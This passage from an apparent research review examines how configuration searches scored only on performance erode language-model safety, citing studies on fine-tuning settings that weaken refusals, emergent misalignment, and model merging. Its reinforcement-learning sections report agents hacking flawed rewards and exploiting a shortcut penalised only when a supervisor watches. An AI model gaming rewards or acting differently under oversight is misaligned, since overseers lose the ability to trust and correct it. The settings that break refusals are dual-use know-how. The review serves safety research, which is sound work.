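To estimate the effect over several generations, we can assume that children inherit a fixed share of each loss and that mutation keeps restoring the original spread and correlation. If children inherit the full loss, five generations at 2.1 points each lower the refusal rate by 10.5 points, from 85% to 74.5%. If they inherit half, the rate falls by about 5.3 points, and if they inherit a fifth, it falls by 2.1. Population-based training is probably near the top of this range because it also copies weights.

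Imperfect inheritance gives less protection than these figures suggest, because developers release a selected model, not one of its children. With half the loss inherited, the fifth generation starts 4.2 points below the original average, and selecting its top 20% leaves the survivors another 2.1 points lower, or 6.3 in total. Releasing a model retrained from the winning configuration with a new seed would, on average, recover the part of the loss that came from luck.

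The 10.5-point fall in the refusal rate also depends on mutation restoring the spread after each round. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that selection among clones rapidly uses up genetic variation, which only mutation can replace. Without mutation or crossover, keeping the top 20% five times in a row is the same as keeping the top 0.032% once. That single cut has an intensity of about 3.67, so the refusal rate falls by only 5.5 points, even with perfect inheritance.

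Selection reduces variation in the score much more than variation in safety. Dekkers's *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance* states that truncation selection multiplies the variance of the score by 1 − k and the variance of a correlated trait by 1 − r²k. Here r is the correlation between the two and k = i(i − t), where i is the mean score of the selected group and t is the cut-off, both in standard deviations from the population mean. Keeping the top 20% gives a k of about 0.78. If the score and the refusal rate have a correlation of −0.3, the variance of the score falls by 78% and the variance of the refusal rate by only 7%. The survivors therefore have similar scores but differ in safety almost as much as the whole population did. Because their scores vary so little, the correlation among them also shrinks to about −0.15. A developer who tests only the finalists for safety could easily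 conclude that the score had little to do with safety.

### Negative, positive and zero correlations

Selecting on the score lowers safety if the correlation is negative, raises it if the correlation is positive, and leaves it to chance if the correlation is zero. The table shows what to expect from the best scorer among 100 random configurations, with the same average of 85% and standard deviation of 5 points.

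| Correlation with the score | Expected refusal rate of the winner | Chance that the winner is more than 5 points below average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 81.2% | 40% |
| 0 | 85.0% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 88.8% | 3% |

If the performance score is negatively correlated with safety, selecting for it reduces safety, usually without the developer knowing by how much. If the correlation is positive, selection improves safety as well. This could happen if badly chosen settings damaged everything a model had learned, including when to refuse. A correlation of 0.3 in either direction is weak, since the score then explains only 9% of the variation in refusal, but a clearly less safe winner is more than ten times as likely at −0.3 as at +0.3.

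When the correlation between the score and the safety property is zero, selecting on the score doesn't change the property on average over many searches. But a developer usually runs one search and releases one model. In Dekkers's formula, setting r to zero leaves the variance of the safety property unchanged, so the winner is effectively a random draw from the population. About 95% of such winners refuse between 75% and 95% of harmful requests, the same range that covers 95% of the original population. Running more trials improves the winner's score but doesn't narrow this range.

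Chance effects can also accumulate over many generations, which biologists call drift. Suppose a search keeps one configuration at a time, and each change it accepts independently moves the refusal rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of changes. It is about 4.5 points after 20 accepted changes, as many as Karpathy's agent found in two days, and 10 points after 100. Keeping several parents slows drift because their random differences partly cancel out. Drift is as likely to improve safety as to damage it, but nothing in the search corrects the damage.

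### More trials, more selection pressure

The best result tends to be more extreme when there are more trials. For draws from a normal distribution, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected best as 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws it is about 3.24. With the correlation of −0.3 and the spread of 5 points, picking the top scorer from 10, 100 or 1,000 trials lowers refusal by an expected 2.3, 3.8 or 4.9 points. The loss grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. Even with ten billion draws, the expected best is only 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected loss is 9.7 points.

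This calculation doesn't involve mutation or crossover, so the expected loss is the same for a random search that keeps the best of 1,000 configurations, or for an engineer who tries 1,000 settings by hand and keeps the best. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) makes a broader argument of this kind. It derives a common form for natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods, in which the main part of each update is a matrix M multiplied by a vector f. In a population, f holds the slope of performance with respect to each trait, and M holds the variances and covariances of the traits. A trait with no effect of its own on performance has a slope of zero, but it still changes if it covaries with a trait that does have an effect.

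Genetic operators can increase the selection pressure, though, because each generation starts from the winners of the last. In the idealised example with full inheritance, five generations at an intensity of 1.40 raise the average score by 7 of the original standard deviations. With a population of 50, that takes 250 trials, whereas random search would not be expected to get that far in ten billion. Real searches fall far short because performance has limits and good changes become harder to find. If the correlation stays the same, the expected loss of safety depends on how far the score has risen, whichever method raised it.

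### When the correlation changes

A correlation between the score and the omitted property, measured in the first generation, describes ordinary configurations. A successful search soon moves on to unusual ones, where the correlation may not hold. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

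Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a metric can break its relationship with the real goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional and extremal forms need only selection pressure, and the paper names evolutionary selection as an important source of that pressure. In a configuration search, the metric is the score and the goal is a model that is both capable and safe.

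Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect score equals the goal plus some error. Selecting the highest score also tends to favor a large error, so the winner is usually not as good as its score. This happens with any imperfect score, including one that is only noisy. The correlation between the score and the goal can stay the same, as it does in all the calculations above.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the score and the goal changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons. The model fitted to ordinary cases may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for.

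A curve can mislead even a careful developer. Let x be the score in standard deviations above the starting average, and suppose the typical refusal rate is

85 + 2x − 0.4x²

Most of the first generation lies between x = −2 and x = 2, where a higher score goes with a higher refusal rate. The developer measures a positive correlation and expects selecting for score to improve safety too. At x = 3.24, about the best of 1,000 random trials, the refusal rate is 87.3%, so the expectation still looks sound. But the refusal rate peaks at x = 2.5, and by x = 7 it would fall to 79.4%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

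The damage from over-optimisation also depends on rare cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. For example, suppose one configuration in 200 has a fault that makes it unsafe and also lifts its score above the score of any configuration without it. The chance that a search chooses a faulty configuration is 5% with 10 trials, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. A safety check on a few dozen random configurations would probably miss the fault.

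Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the metric without a corresponding change in the goal. A search over a fixed list of numbers has few ways to do this, but a search that rewrites code has many. In Si and colleagues' experiment, for example, some proposals let a model read ahead in its test text. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own, so it does not arise when the search only varies learning rates and batch sizes.

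### Must an omitted property fall to its minimum?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than the correlation formula gives. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine maximises an objective that counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, and each has a lowest possible value. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could still improve its objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource for a counted one, so the state would not be final.

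A second theorem sets out when an omitted attribute at its minimum is disastrous. The main condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact (closed and bounded). If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, full optimisation pushes the person's utility below any chosen level. The result doesn't depend on which optimisation algorithm the machine uses.

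The paper illustrates the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the person's utility is their sum. If no attribute can fall below zero, utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute equals 5. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the other two at zero, so utility drops to about 14.1. The loss is substantial, but it is limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero.

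These assumptions fit some configuration searches better than others. The shared resource is realistic when a setting divides a fixed budget. In a training mixture of fixed size, every extra mathematics problem displaces something else, possibly an example of refusing a harmful request. Selecting only on mathematics scores then favors removing the safety examples entirely. A learning rate doesn't divide a budget, and the best value for the task might also be the best for safety. The proof also assumes that the machine can always give up a little of an omitted attribute to gain some of a counted one. But a search over a dozen settings can produce only certain combinations of capability and safety, and the highest-scoring one may be safe.

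The assumption of unlimited optimisation fits worse. The theorems describe where a process ends up if it eventually maximises the objective or increases it forever, while a typical search stops after a few hundred trials. In the recommender example, utility rises at first and falls only later, so stopping early could leave the person better off. Fixed ranges for the settings also limit how bad the outcome can be. A refusal rate can't fall below zero, although a public chatbot that refused nothing would still be a bad outcome. For a bounded search, the theorems show that selection pushes towards less safety, but we can't use them to predict how far safety will fall.

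They do suggest one reason why a correlation might change sign during a search. Most configurations in a first generation are probably wasteful, so a better learning rate could improve both capability and safety, giving a positive correlation. As the search removes wasteful configurations, the remaining ways to raise the score increasingly involve trade-offs. Where capability and safety share a budget, the correlation among the top-scoring configurations would then become negative. The wide spread of fairness among the top models in the bank-fraud study suggests that many searches stop before they reach that point.

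Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that improving an incomplete objective can improve a person's overall utility, but only near the starting point. This holds if the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to gain something on a counted one, and if the objective counts the attributes that currently matter most to the person, relative to the resources they use. Farther from the starting point, the person has to choose the objective again or stop the optimisation. Lehman mentions the related idea of accepting a good enough result in evolutionary search instead of pursuing the highest possible score, since side effects may often come from extreme optimisation.

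## Which training settings change a model's safety, and do the safer ones perform worse?

Ordinary settings such as the learning rate can change how often a language model complies with harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The safer values sometimes perform as well as the others and sometimes worse, so selecting for performance can make models more or less safe. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples.

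### Gentler training on harmless data

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models that already refused most harmful requests. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. After standard fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 83 of 520 harmful prompts (15.96%). With better-chosen settings, they succeeded on 24 (4.62%).

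The researchers varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the adjustments from several batches before updating the weights, which has much the same effect as using a larger batch. The safer configurations had lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation, all of which make training smoother.

Gentle training is also slower, and a model that has learned little may be safe only because it has hardly changed. Kim and colleagues therefore gave the slower configurations more epochs and measured usefulness alongside safety, mainly with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades a model's conversational answers out of 10. The safer configuration scored 4.89, and standard fine-tuning scored 4.46. On Alpaca, a second harmless dataset, the safer configuration reduced attack success from 18.46% to 8.08%, but it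 also slightly lowered the MT-Bench score, from 4.98 to 4.67.

Those attack success rates come from a program that counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "illegal", which a harmful answer can also contain. Scores from a language-model judge also improved for Dolly, but by less, from 1.594 to 1.338 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

Other measures of usefulness gave conflicting results. The table compares standard fine-tuning on Dolly with the safer settings for three models. The harmless prompts are complex requests that a model should answer, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are accurate.

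| Model | Attack success rate | Score on harmless prompts | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 15.96% → 4.62% | 80.48 → 74.76 | 32.58 → 37.22 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 63.46% → 13.27% | 88.57 → 80.00 | 32.45 → 42.61 |
| Phi, 3 billion | 49.04% → 18.27% | 82.86 → 77.62 | 37.27 → 40.59 |

A search would have picked the safer configuration every time if it scored these models on TruthfulQA, and never if it scored them on harmless prompts.

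### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain their results using the "safety basin", an idea from a 2024 study by Peng and colleagues. The basin is the region around a model's original weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. High learning rates and small batches can push the model out of it. Kim and colleagues argue that the model stays useful across a wider region, so it can leave the basin without becoming obviously less useful.

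Adding random noise to a model's weights, without any training, eliminated refusals at a noise level of 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly. Among fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved farther from the original tended to have higher attack success rates. Blending some of the original weights back in lowered these rates.

The researchers kept a running average of the weights during training. This average has its own setting to tune, η, which controls how much of the older weights it retains.

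| η | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 10.19% | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 3.29 |

Raising η from 0.01 to 0.25 improved both safety and usefulness. Raising it further to 0.4 made the model safer still but lowered usefulness by a full point. The correlation between safety and usefulness can therefore change sign as a single setting varies.

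*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds evidence that general drift is enough to damage refusals. It used small sets of harmless examples to fine-tune models that started with an attack success rate of 0%. In one case, choosing examples whose updates conflicted less with safety training lowered the rate after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%. But even the least conflicting sets of 100 examples left every model above 52%.

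The loss of safety depends on the training data as well as on how far the weights move from the original. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from a third dataset, ORCA, the attack success rate was zero. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* separated the effect of new content from that of fine-tuning itself by training models on their own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. These models were much less harmful than models trained on the datasets' original answers, which suggests that the new content does more damage than the fine-tuning process. A search that varies only the learning rate and batch size may therefore have limited control over safety.

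### When the higher learning rate scores better

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found, in *DataRx*, the conflict between safety and performance that Kim and colleagues had mostly avoided. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation, and compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. They measured the loss of safety as the attack success rate after fine-tuning minus the rate before it.

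The higher rate gave better accuracy on most tasks. It also caused a substantially larger loss of safety in all three models and on most tasks. A search scored only on accuracy would therefore tend to choose the higher rate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that ordinary users may do the same. Their result challenges an earlier finding that people who fine-tune on a harmless task are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

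The safer settings barely reduced usefulness in one study but reduced it much more in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this, including how they measured usefulness. MT-Bench tests general conversation, which the original model had already learned and which fine-tuning can make worse. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat's MT-Bench score fell from 5.40 to 3.36 after fine-tuning on all of Dolly. Staying close to the original weights can therefore help both conversation and safety, whereas measuring accuracy on a specific task favors settings that let the model change more.

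The studies also differed in training length. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch, so the run with the lower learning rate may not have finished learning. Kim and colleagues added epochs to allow for this. A search that can also vary the number of epochs might find a slow, long run that is both accurate and safe. Slow training is at a disadvantage when a search gives every configuration the same short time, as Karpathy's autoresearch does with its five-minute limit.

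The studies also updated the models differently. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while Kim and colleagues mainly updated every weight. LoRA usually takes higher learning rates, so the same rate does not necessarily change a model equally under both methods. When Kim and colleagues tried LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate fell to 3.72%.

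The models also differed in how safe they were at the start. On one test set, Zhang and colleagues measured initial attack success rates of 9.5% for Qwen2.5, 12.75% for Llama 3 and 65.5% for Mistral. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate, so a cautious setting may not be enough to protect a model with weak refusals.

Neither study isolated these differences, so it is unclear which matters most. Together they show that safety and performance can be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the setting, the task and the measure. A developer can't safely assume that the correlation found in one project will have the same sign in another.

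### A choice that accuracy barely registers

Zhang and colleagues also added one safety example to the training data for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples at random from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on school mathematics, with attack success averaged over three test sets.

| Training data | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
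|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 66.19% | 30.96% |
| With 1% from Aegis | 66.19% | 5.37% |
| With 1% from BeaverTails | 65.81% | 67.68% |

Models trained on these mixtures have nearly the same accuracy, but the least safe is more than twelve times as likely as the safest to give a harmful answer. The researchers attribute the poor result with BeaverTails to noisy examples, including some in which the response answers a harmful question instead of refusing it. In a search over mixtures that selects for accuracy, small random differences could decide which of these models is chosen.

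The safer mixtures can still make models worse in ways that task accuracy doesn't measure. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data, models that gave fewer harmful answers generally also refused more harmless requests. The lower scores on harmless prompts that Kim and colleagues found may reflect a similar problem.

### Batch size and the starting model

Guan and colleagues studied a more hostile case, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples picked from harmless datasets because each had an unusually large effect on the model. A judge then rated the model's answers to harmful prompts from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful). With learning rates above 0.00005, harmfulness rose to a plateau. This agrees with the other studies, which found lower rates safer.

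The batch-size results are less consistent. Guan and colleagues tried batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples, and harmfulness tended to peak between 10 and 20. But when the unusual examples made up only 1% of a larger set of 2,000, smaller batches led to substantially more harm. They point out that people with little computing power, who often have to use small batches, may face a greater risk. Batch size is hard to study by itself because it also changes the number of updates. Five epochs on 100 examples take 250 updates with batches of 2 but only 25 with batches of 20.

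In a further experiment, higher learning rates left the model less harmful, the reverse of their usual effect. The researchers first made the model harmful with the 100 examples, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Harmfulness was 3.39 after clinical training at a rate of 0.000005, 3.20 at 0.000008 and 2.78 at 0.00002. A model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31.

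A higher learning rate probably erases more of what the model learned before, whether that was refusing harmful requests or answering them. A low rate is safer if the starting model is safe, but it can preserve a defect the model already has. In population-based training, later settings act on weights copied from earlier models, so which learning rate is safer depends on whether those models were safe.

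### Stopping early or training longer

Training length has no consistent effect on safety either. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested four models over five epochs of fine-tuning on tasks with checkable answers. Task accuracy was generally highest after the last epoch, so most developers would choose that version. Safety usually got worse in the first two epochs and then improved. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average at the end.

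On these tasks, then, a search that favours accuracy would often choose a safer model than one trained for only an epoch or two. Some of the measurements are doubtful, though, because the automated judge sometimes marked incoherent answers as unsafe.

Longer training has the opposite effect when the training examples contain bad behavior. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model deceptive or violent on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, with two random seeds for each open model. Only two of the 12 showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three more showed it with one.

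The researchers saved each open model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not measurably less aligned than the same model trained on secure code. Across the seven affected runs, that version had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of them. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment then deteriorated sharply. The researchers couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

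A developer who measures both task performance and alignment would seem to give up little performance by choosing the safer settings. A search that measures only task performance would still select more misaligned models to gain the last few percentage points. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that, in a model trained on risky financial advice, misalignment usually grew as the error on the training task fell, while changes to the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

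### Settings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, settings can also affect how readily a model exploits a flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic study with four simulations: road traffic, COVID response, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained each agent on a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of what they wanted, and evaluated it on the true reward. They varied model size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

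In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small models slowed the other cars slightly and merged. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the passengers stuck, so the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell.

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases behaviour changed suddenly as models grew. In the Atari game, longer training at first improved both rewards, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. A search scored on the proxy would therefore favour larger models and longer training, but would have roughly no preference between finer and coarser control,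 even though this setting also affected the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also found that agents exploited the differences between the proxy and true rewards even though the two had a strong positive correlation in most cases. The correlation was weaker in trained agents than in agents at the start of training, so measuring it early could give false reassurance.

Research on language models has found similar effects of training length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using a reward from another model that predicts which answers people prefer. Longer training kept raising that reward, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

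The evidence on model size is less clear. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds. Each world had an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden reward that measured the intended behaviour. In a boat race, models stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

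In a second world, taking a shortcut brought a penalty only when a supervisor was present. Two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, so it did better on both measures, but the gap between observed and hidden reward stayed at about 15.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried a method that gives credit to individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for more varied output. None of these removed the exploit. A small bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. The models found the shortcut so early that they never tried the safe route. If no available configuration leads a model to try the intended behaviour, a search over configurations can't select for it.

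The KL penalty is a more promising setting. It discourages a model from moving far from a reference model, usually the one it started as. This can protect good behaviour in the reference model, but it also limits learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% and cancelled a reduction in reward hacking that training otherwise produced. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of honest and hacked solutions is better than the mix training would reach.

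*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically updating the reference model worked better than weakening the penalty. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a different penalty, built into the reward, and found that reward hacking on two sets of programming problems fell as the penalty increased.

### The settings compared

| Change in setting | Effect on safety | Effect on performance | Strength of evidence |
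|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate in fine-tuning | Usually safer, but can preserve an existing defect | Lower accuracy on most tasks after one epoch; similar conversation scores with more epochs | Fairly strong for safety in small models; mixed for performance |
| Larger batches or more gradient accumulation | Often safer, though one batch-size test peaked in the middle | Similar conversation scores with more epochs | Limited; batch-size results conflict |
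| More epochs on harmless tasks | Often worse at first, then better | Usually higher accuracy | Moderate: four models, with some unreliable safety judgments |
| More steps on insecure code | Worse in models prone to emergent misalignment | Small further gains | Moderate: seven affected runs |
| Longer reinforcement learning on a flawed reward | Often worse eventually | Reward keeps rising | Fairly strong: simulations and language models agree |
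| Larger model in reinforcement learning | Worse for five of nine proxies in simulations; sometimes better in language models | Usually higher reward | Mixed |
| Stronger KL penalty | Depends on the starting model | Can lower accuracy | Limited |

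## What happened in experiments where the search ignored safety?

In most experiments, a search that ignored safety selected a less safe model, but how much less safe depended heavily on what the score measured. Few researchers have tested this directly. The closest test used model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one. Other evidence comes from searches over network designs and from AI agents that revise their own methods.

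### Evolutionary merging with and without safety data

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) used CMA-ES to choose how to merge language models. In one experiment, they merged Llama 3, a general chat model with 8 billion parameters, with OpenBioLLM, a model specialized in biology and medicine. Llama 3 responded safely to 97.9% of harmful prompts, and OpenBioLLM to 48.3%.

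Merging begins by subtracting the chat model's weights from the expert's, which gives the set of changes that made the expert an expert:

τ = θ_expert − θ_chat

In its simplest form, the merged model is the chat model plus some proportion λ of those changes:

θ_merged = θ_chat + λτ

The proportion λ is the merging weight, which gives the chat model at 0 and the expert at 1. With several experts, each has its own λ. CMA-ES chooses these weights and the other settings of the merging method. Because the source models receive no further training, results about merging weights may not carry over to training settings such as learning rates or batch sizes.

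The score required two sets of 1,000 questions with answers. For the safety set, a language model without safety training wrote harmful questions, and every source model responded to them. LLaMA-Guard-2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, identified the refusals, and the researchers randomly chose one refusal to keep for each question. For the domain set, the expert model wrote and answered questions in its own field.

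The search then looked for the merged model with the lowest value of

L_merge = L_safety + α · L_expert

Each L measures how poorly the merged model predicts the stored answers. The weight α sets how much the domain answers count relative to the refusals, and Hammoud and colleagues chose 0.3. For example, suppose merge A has a safety loss of 1.0 and a domain loss of 1.5, while merge B has 1.3 and 1.0. With α at 0.3, the search prefers A because its total loss is lower (1.45 versus 1.60). With α at 1, it prefers B (2.3 versus 2.5). The version of the search that ignored safety left out the safety loss, so it would also prefer B.

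The researchers gave each merged model 1,733 unsafe prompts from a public dataset and used LLaMA-Guard-2 to measure the percentage of safe responses. They measured domain accuracy with standard exam-style benchmarks. Neither measure counts refusals of harmless requests. The same classifier selected the refusals used in the score, which may slightly favour the search that included safety.

The table shows safe responses and domain accuracy as percentages. Grid search, the baseline, tries many combinations of settings from a fixed list. TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP are merging methods. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts between the rest, DARE-TIES also drops some changes at random, and SLERP blends two models along a curve instead of a straight line. The second pair combined Mistral, a chat model, with MAmmoTH, a model specialized in science and mathematics.

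| Models and method | Grid search | Evolution, domain data only | Evolution, domain and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, TIES | 89.3 / 74.1 | 79.8 / 73.2 | 96.0 / 73.6 |
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, DARE-TIES | 89.3 / 74.1 | 80.1 / 73.8 | 96.1 / 73.8 |
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, SLERP | 82.3 / 74.1 | 86.0 / 74.2 | 90.7 / 74.2 |
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, TIES | 72.7 / 53.7 | 61.6 / 52.0 | 78.1 / 54.2 |
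| Mistral + MAmmoTH, DARE-TIES | 72.9 / 53.3 | 60.6 / 51.7 | 78.3 / 54.0 |
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, SLERP | 75.1 / 53.7 | 71.9 / 52.9 | 77.6 / 54.0 |

Adding safety data to the score made the chosen model safer in all six comparisons, and accuracy never fell. With 1,733 prompts, the sampling error is about one percentage point. The results don't include repeated searches, so the variation between runs is unknown, but most of the differences are large.

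The biggest loss came from merging Mistral, MAmmoTH and the mathematics expert WizardMath. On their own, they gave 91.6%, 65.0% and 80.0% safe responses. With TIES, evolution on domain data, which ignored safety, produced a merged model with 49.1% safe responses, fewer than any of the three source models. Grid search produced one with 76.5%, and evolution with safety data produced one with 76.6%.

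### How much of the loss came from leaving safety out?

The first two columns of the table compare grid search with an evolutionary search, and both ignored safety. For every method, Hammoud and colleagues report the merged model with the best domain accuracy. In the three-model TIES merge, grid search did as well on safety as the evolutionary search that included safety data. These results therefore don't show by themselves that evolutionary search damages safety and that safety data repairs it.

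Evolution on domain data also did worse than grid search on the domain task itself in most comparisons. With TIES, it lost 9.5 points of safety and 0.9 points of accuracy on the biology pair, so a trade-off between safety and knowledge doesn't explain the result. More likely, the score was a poor measure of domain knowledge. It measured how well a merged model reproduced the expert's answers to the expert's own questions, and the expert was the less safe model. Making the merged model more like the expert could raise this score while reducing both safety and accuracy on real exams.

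A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the synthetic biology questions with real ones from the benchmarks' validation sets, which they did not use for the final test. Evolution on domain data alone then produced 89.7% safe responses, up from 79.8% and about the same as grid search. Adding safety data, this time with harmful questions from a public dataset, raised this to 96.2% without changing accuracy. Leaving out safety lowered the share of safe responses by 16.2 points with the synthetic questions but only 6.5 with the real ones. A better measure of the task removed more than half of the loss, even though it didn't measure safety.

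When Llama and OpenBioLLM were merged with SLERP, the evolutionary search that ignored safety chose a safer model than grid search did, with 86.0% safe responses compared with 82.3%, and almost identical accuracy. Three merges of the same two models all had 74.1% accuracy but gave 82.3%, 89.3% and 92.6% safe responses, so accuracy revealed little about their safety. The safest of the three came from LM-Cocktail, which calculates the merging weights with a formula instead of searching for them.

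LM-Cocktail also gives some evidence about selection pressure, because it used the same synthetic domain data as the evolutionary search. Its merged models were safer than the corresponding TIES models from the evolutionary search: 92.6% versus 79.8% for the biology pair, 72.5% versus 61.6% for the science pair, and 62.3% versus 49.1% for the three-model merge. We would expect this if optimising a flawed score harder did more damage. However, LM-Cocktail also blends the models differently, and the gap in the science pair almost disappears when the evolutionary search uses SLERP.

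Including safety in the score mattered more than how the score's two parts were balanced. For the biology pair with TIES, raising α from 0.3 to 1 lowered safe responses from 96.0% to 88.9% and left accuracy at 73.4%. Accuracy remained competitive even with α at zero, which removes the domain data. Running the search for 200 steps instead of 100 raised safe responses to 97.3% but lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%. The best merges for safety and for accuracy were therefore close but not identical.

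Safety data can't make up for unsafe source models. The method needs at least one source model that refuses harmful requests, because the researchers discarded any harmful question that none of the models refused. The amount of safety a merged model keeps also varies. With TIES, the best merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM scored within 2 points of Llama on safety, while the best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 13 points below Mistral.

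### Later merging experiments

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, ran a simpler experiment without evolutionary search. They blended a base model, trained only to predict text, with its instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. They tested nine mixtures, from 10% to 90% of the instruct model. Because only one setting varied, it is easy to see which mixture an accurate search would pick under different scores.

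The table shows the results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Share of instruct model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
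| 90% | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 100% (instruct model) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

A search scored on MMLU-Pro would choose the 40% mixture, which has lost essentially all of the instruct model's safety gain on ToxiGen. A search scored on IFEval would keep the instruct model unchanged, which is the safest option. Both searches use the same models and setting, so the choice of capability test alone determines whether the search preserves safety.

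The loss is also sudden. If safety changed in proportion to the mixture, the 90% mixture would score about 82 on ToxiGen, but it scored 58.2. A developer who tested only the two original models would badly underestimate the effect of adding a little of the base model.

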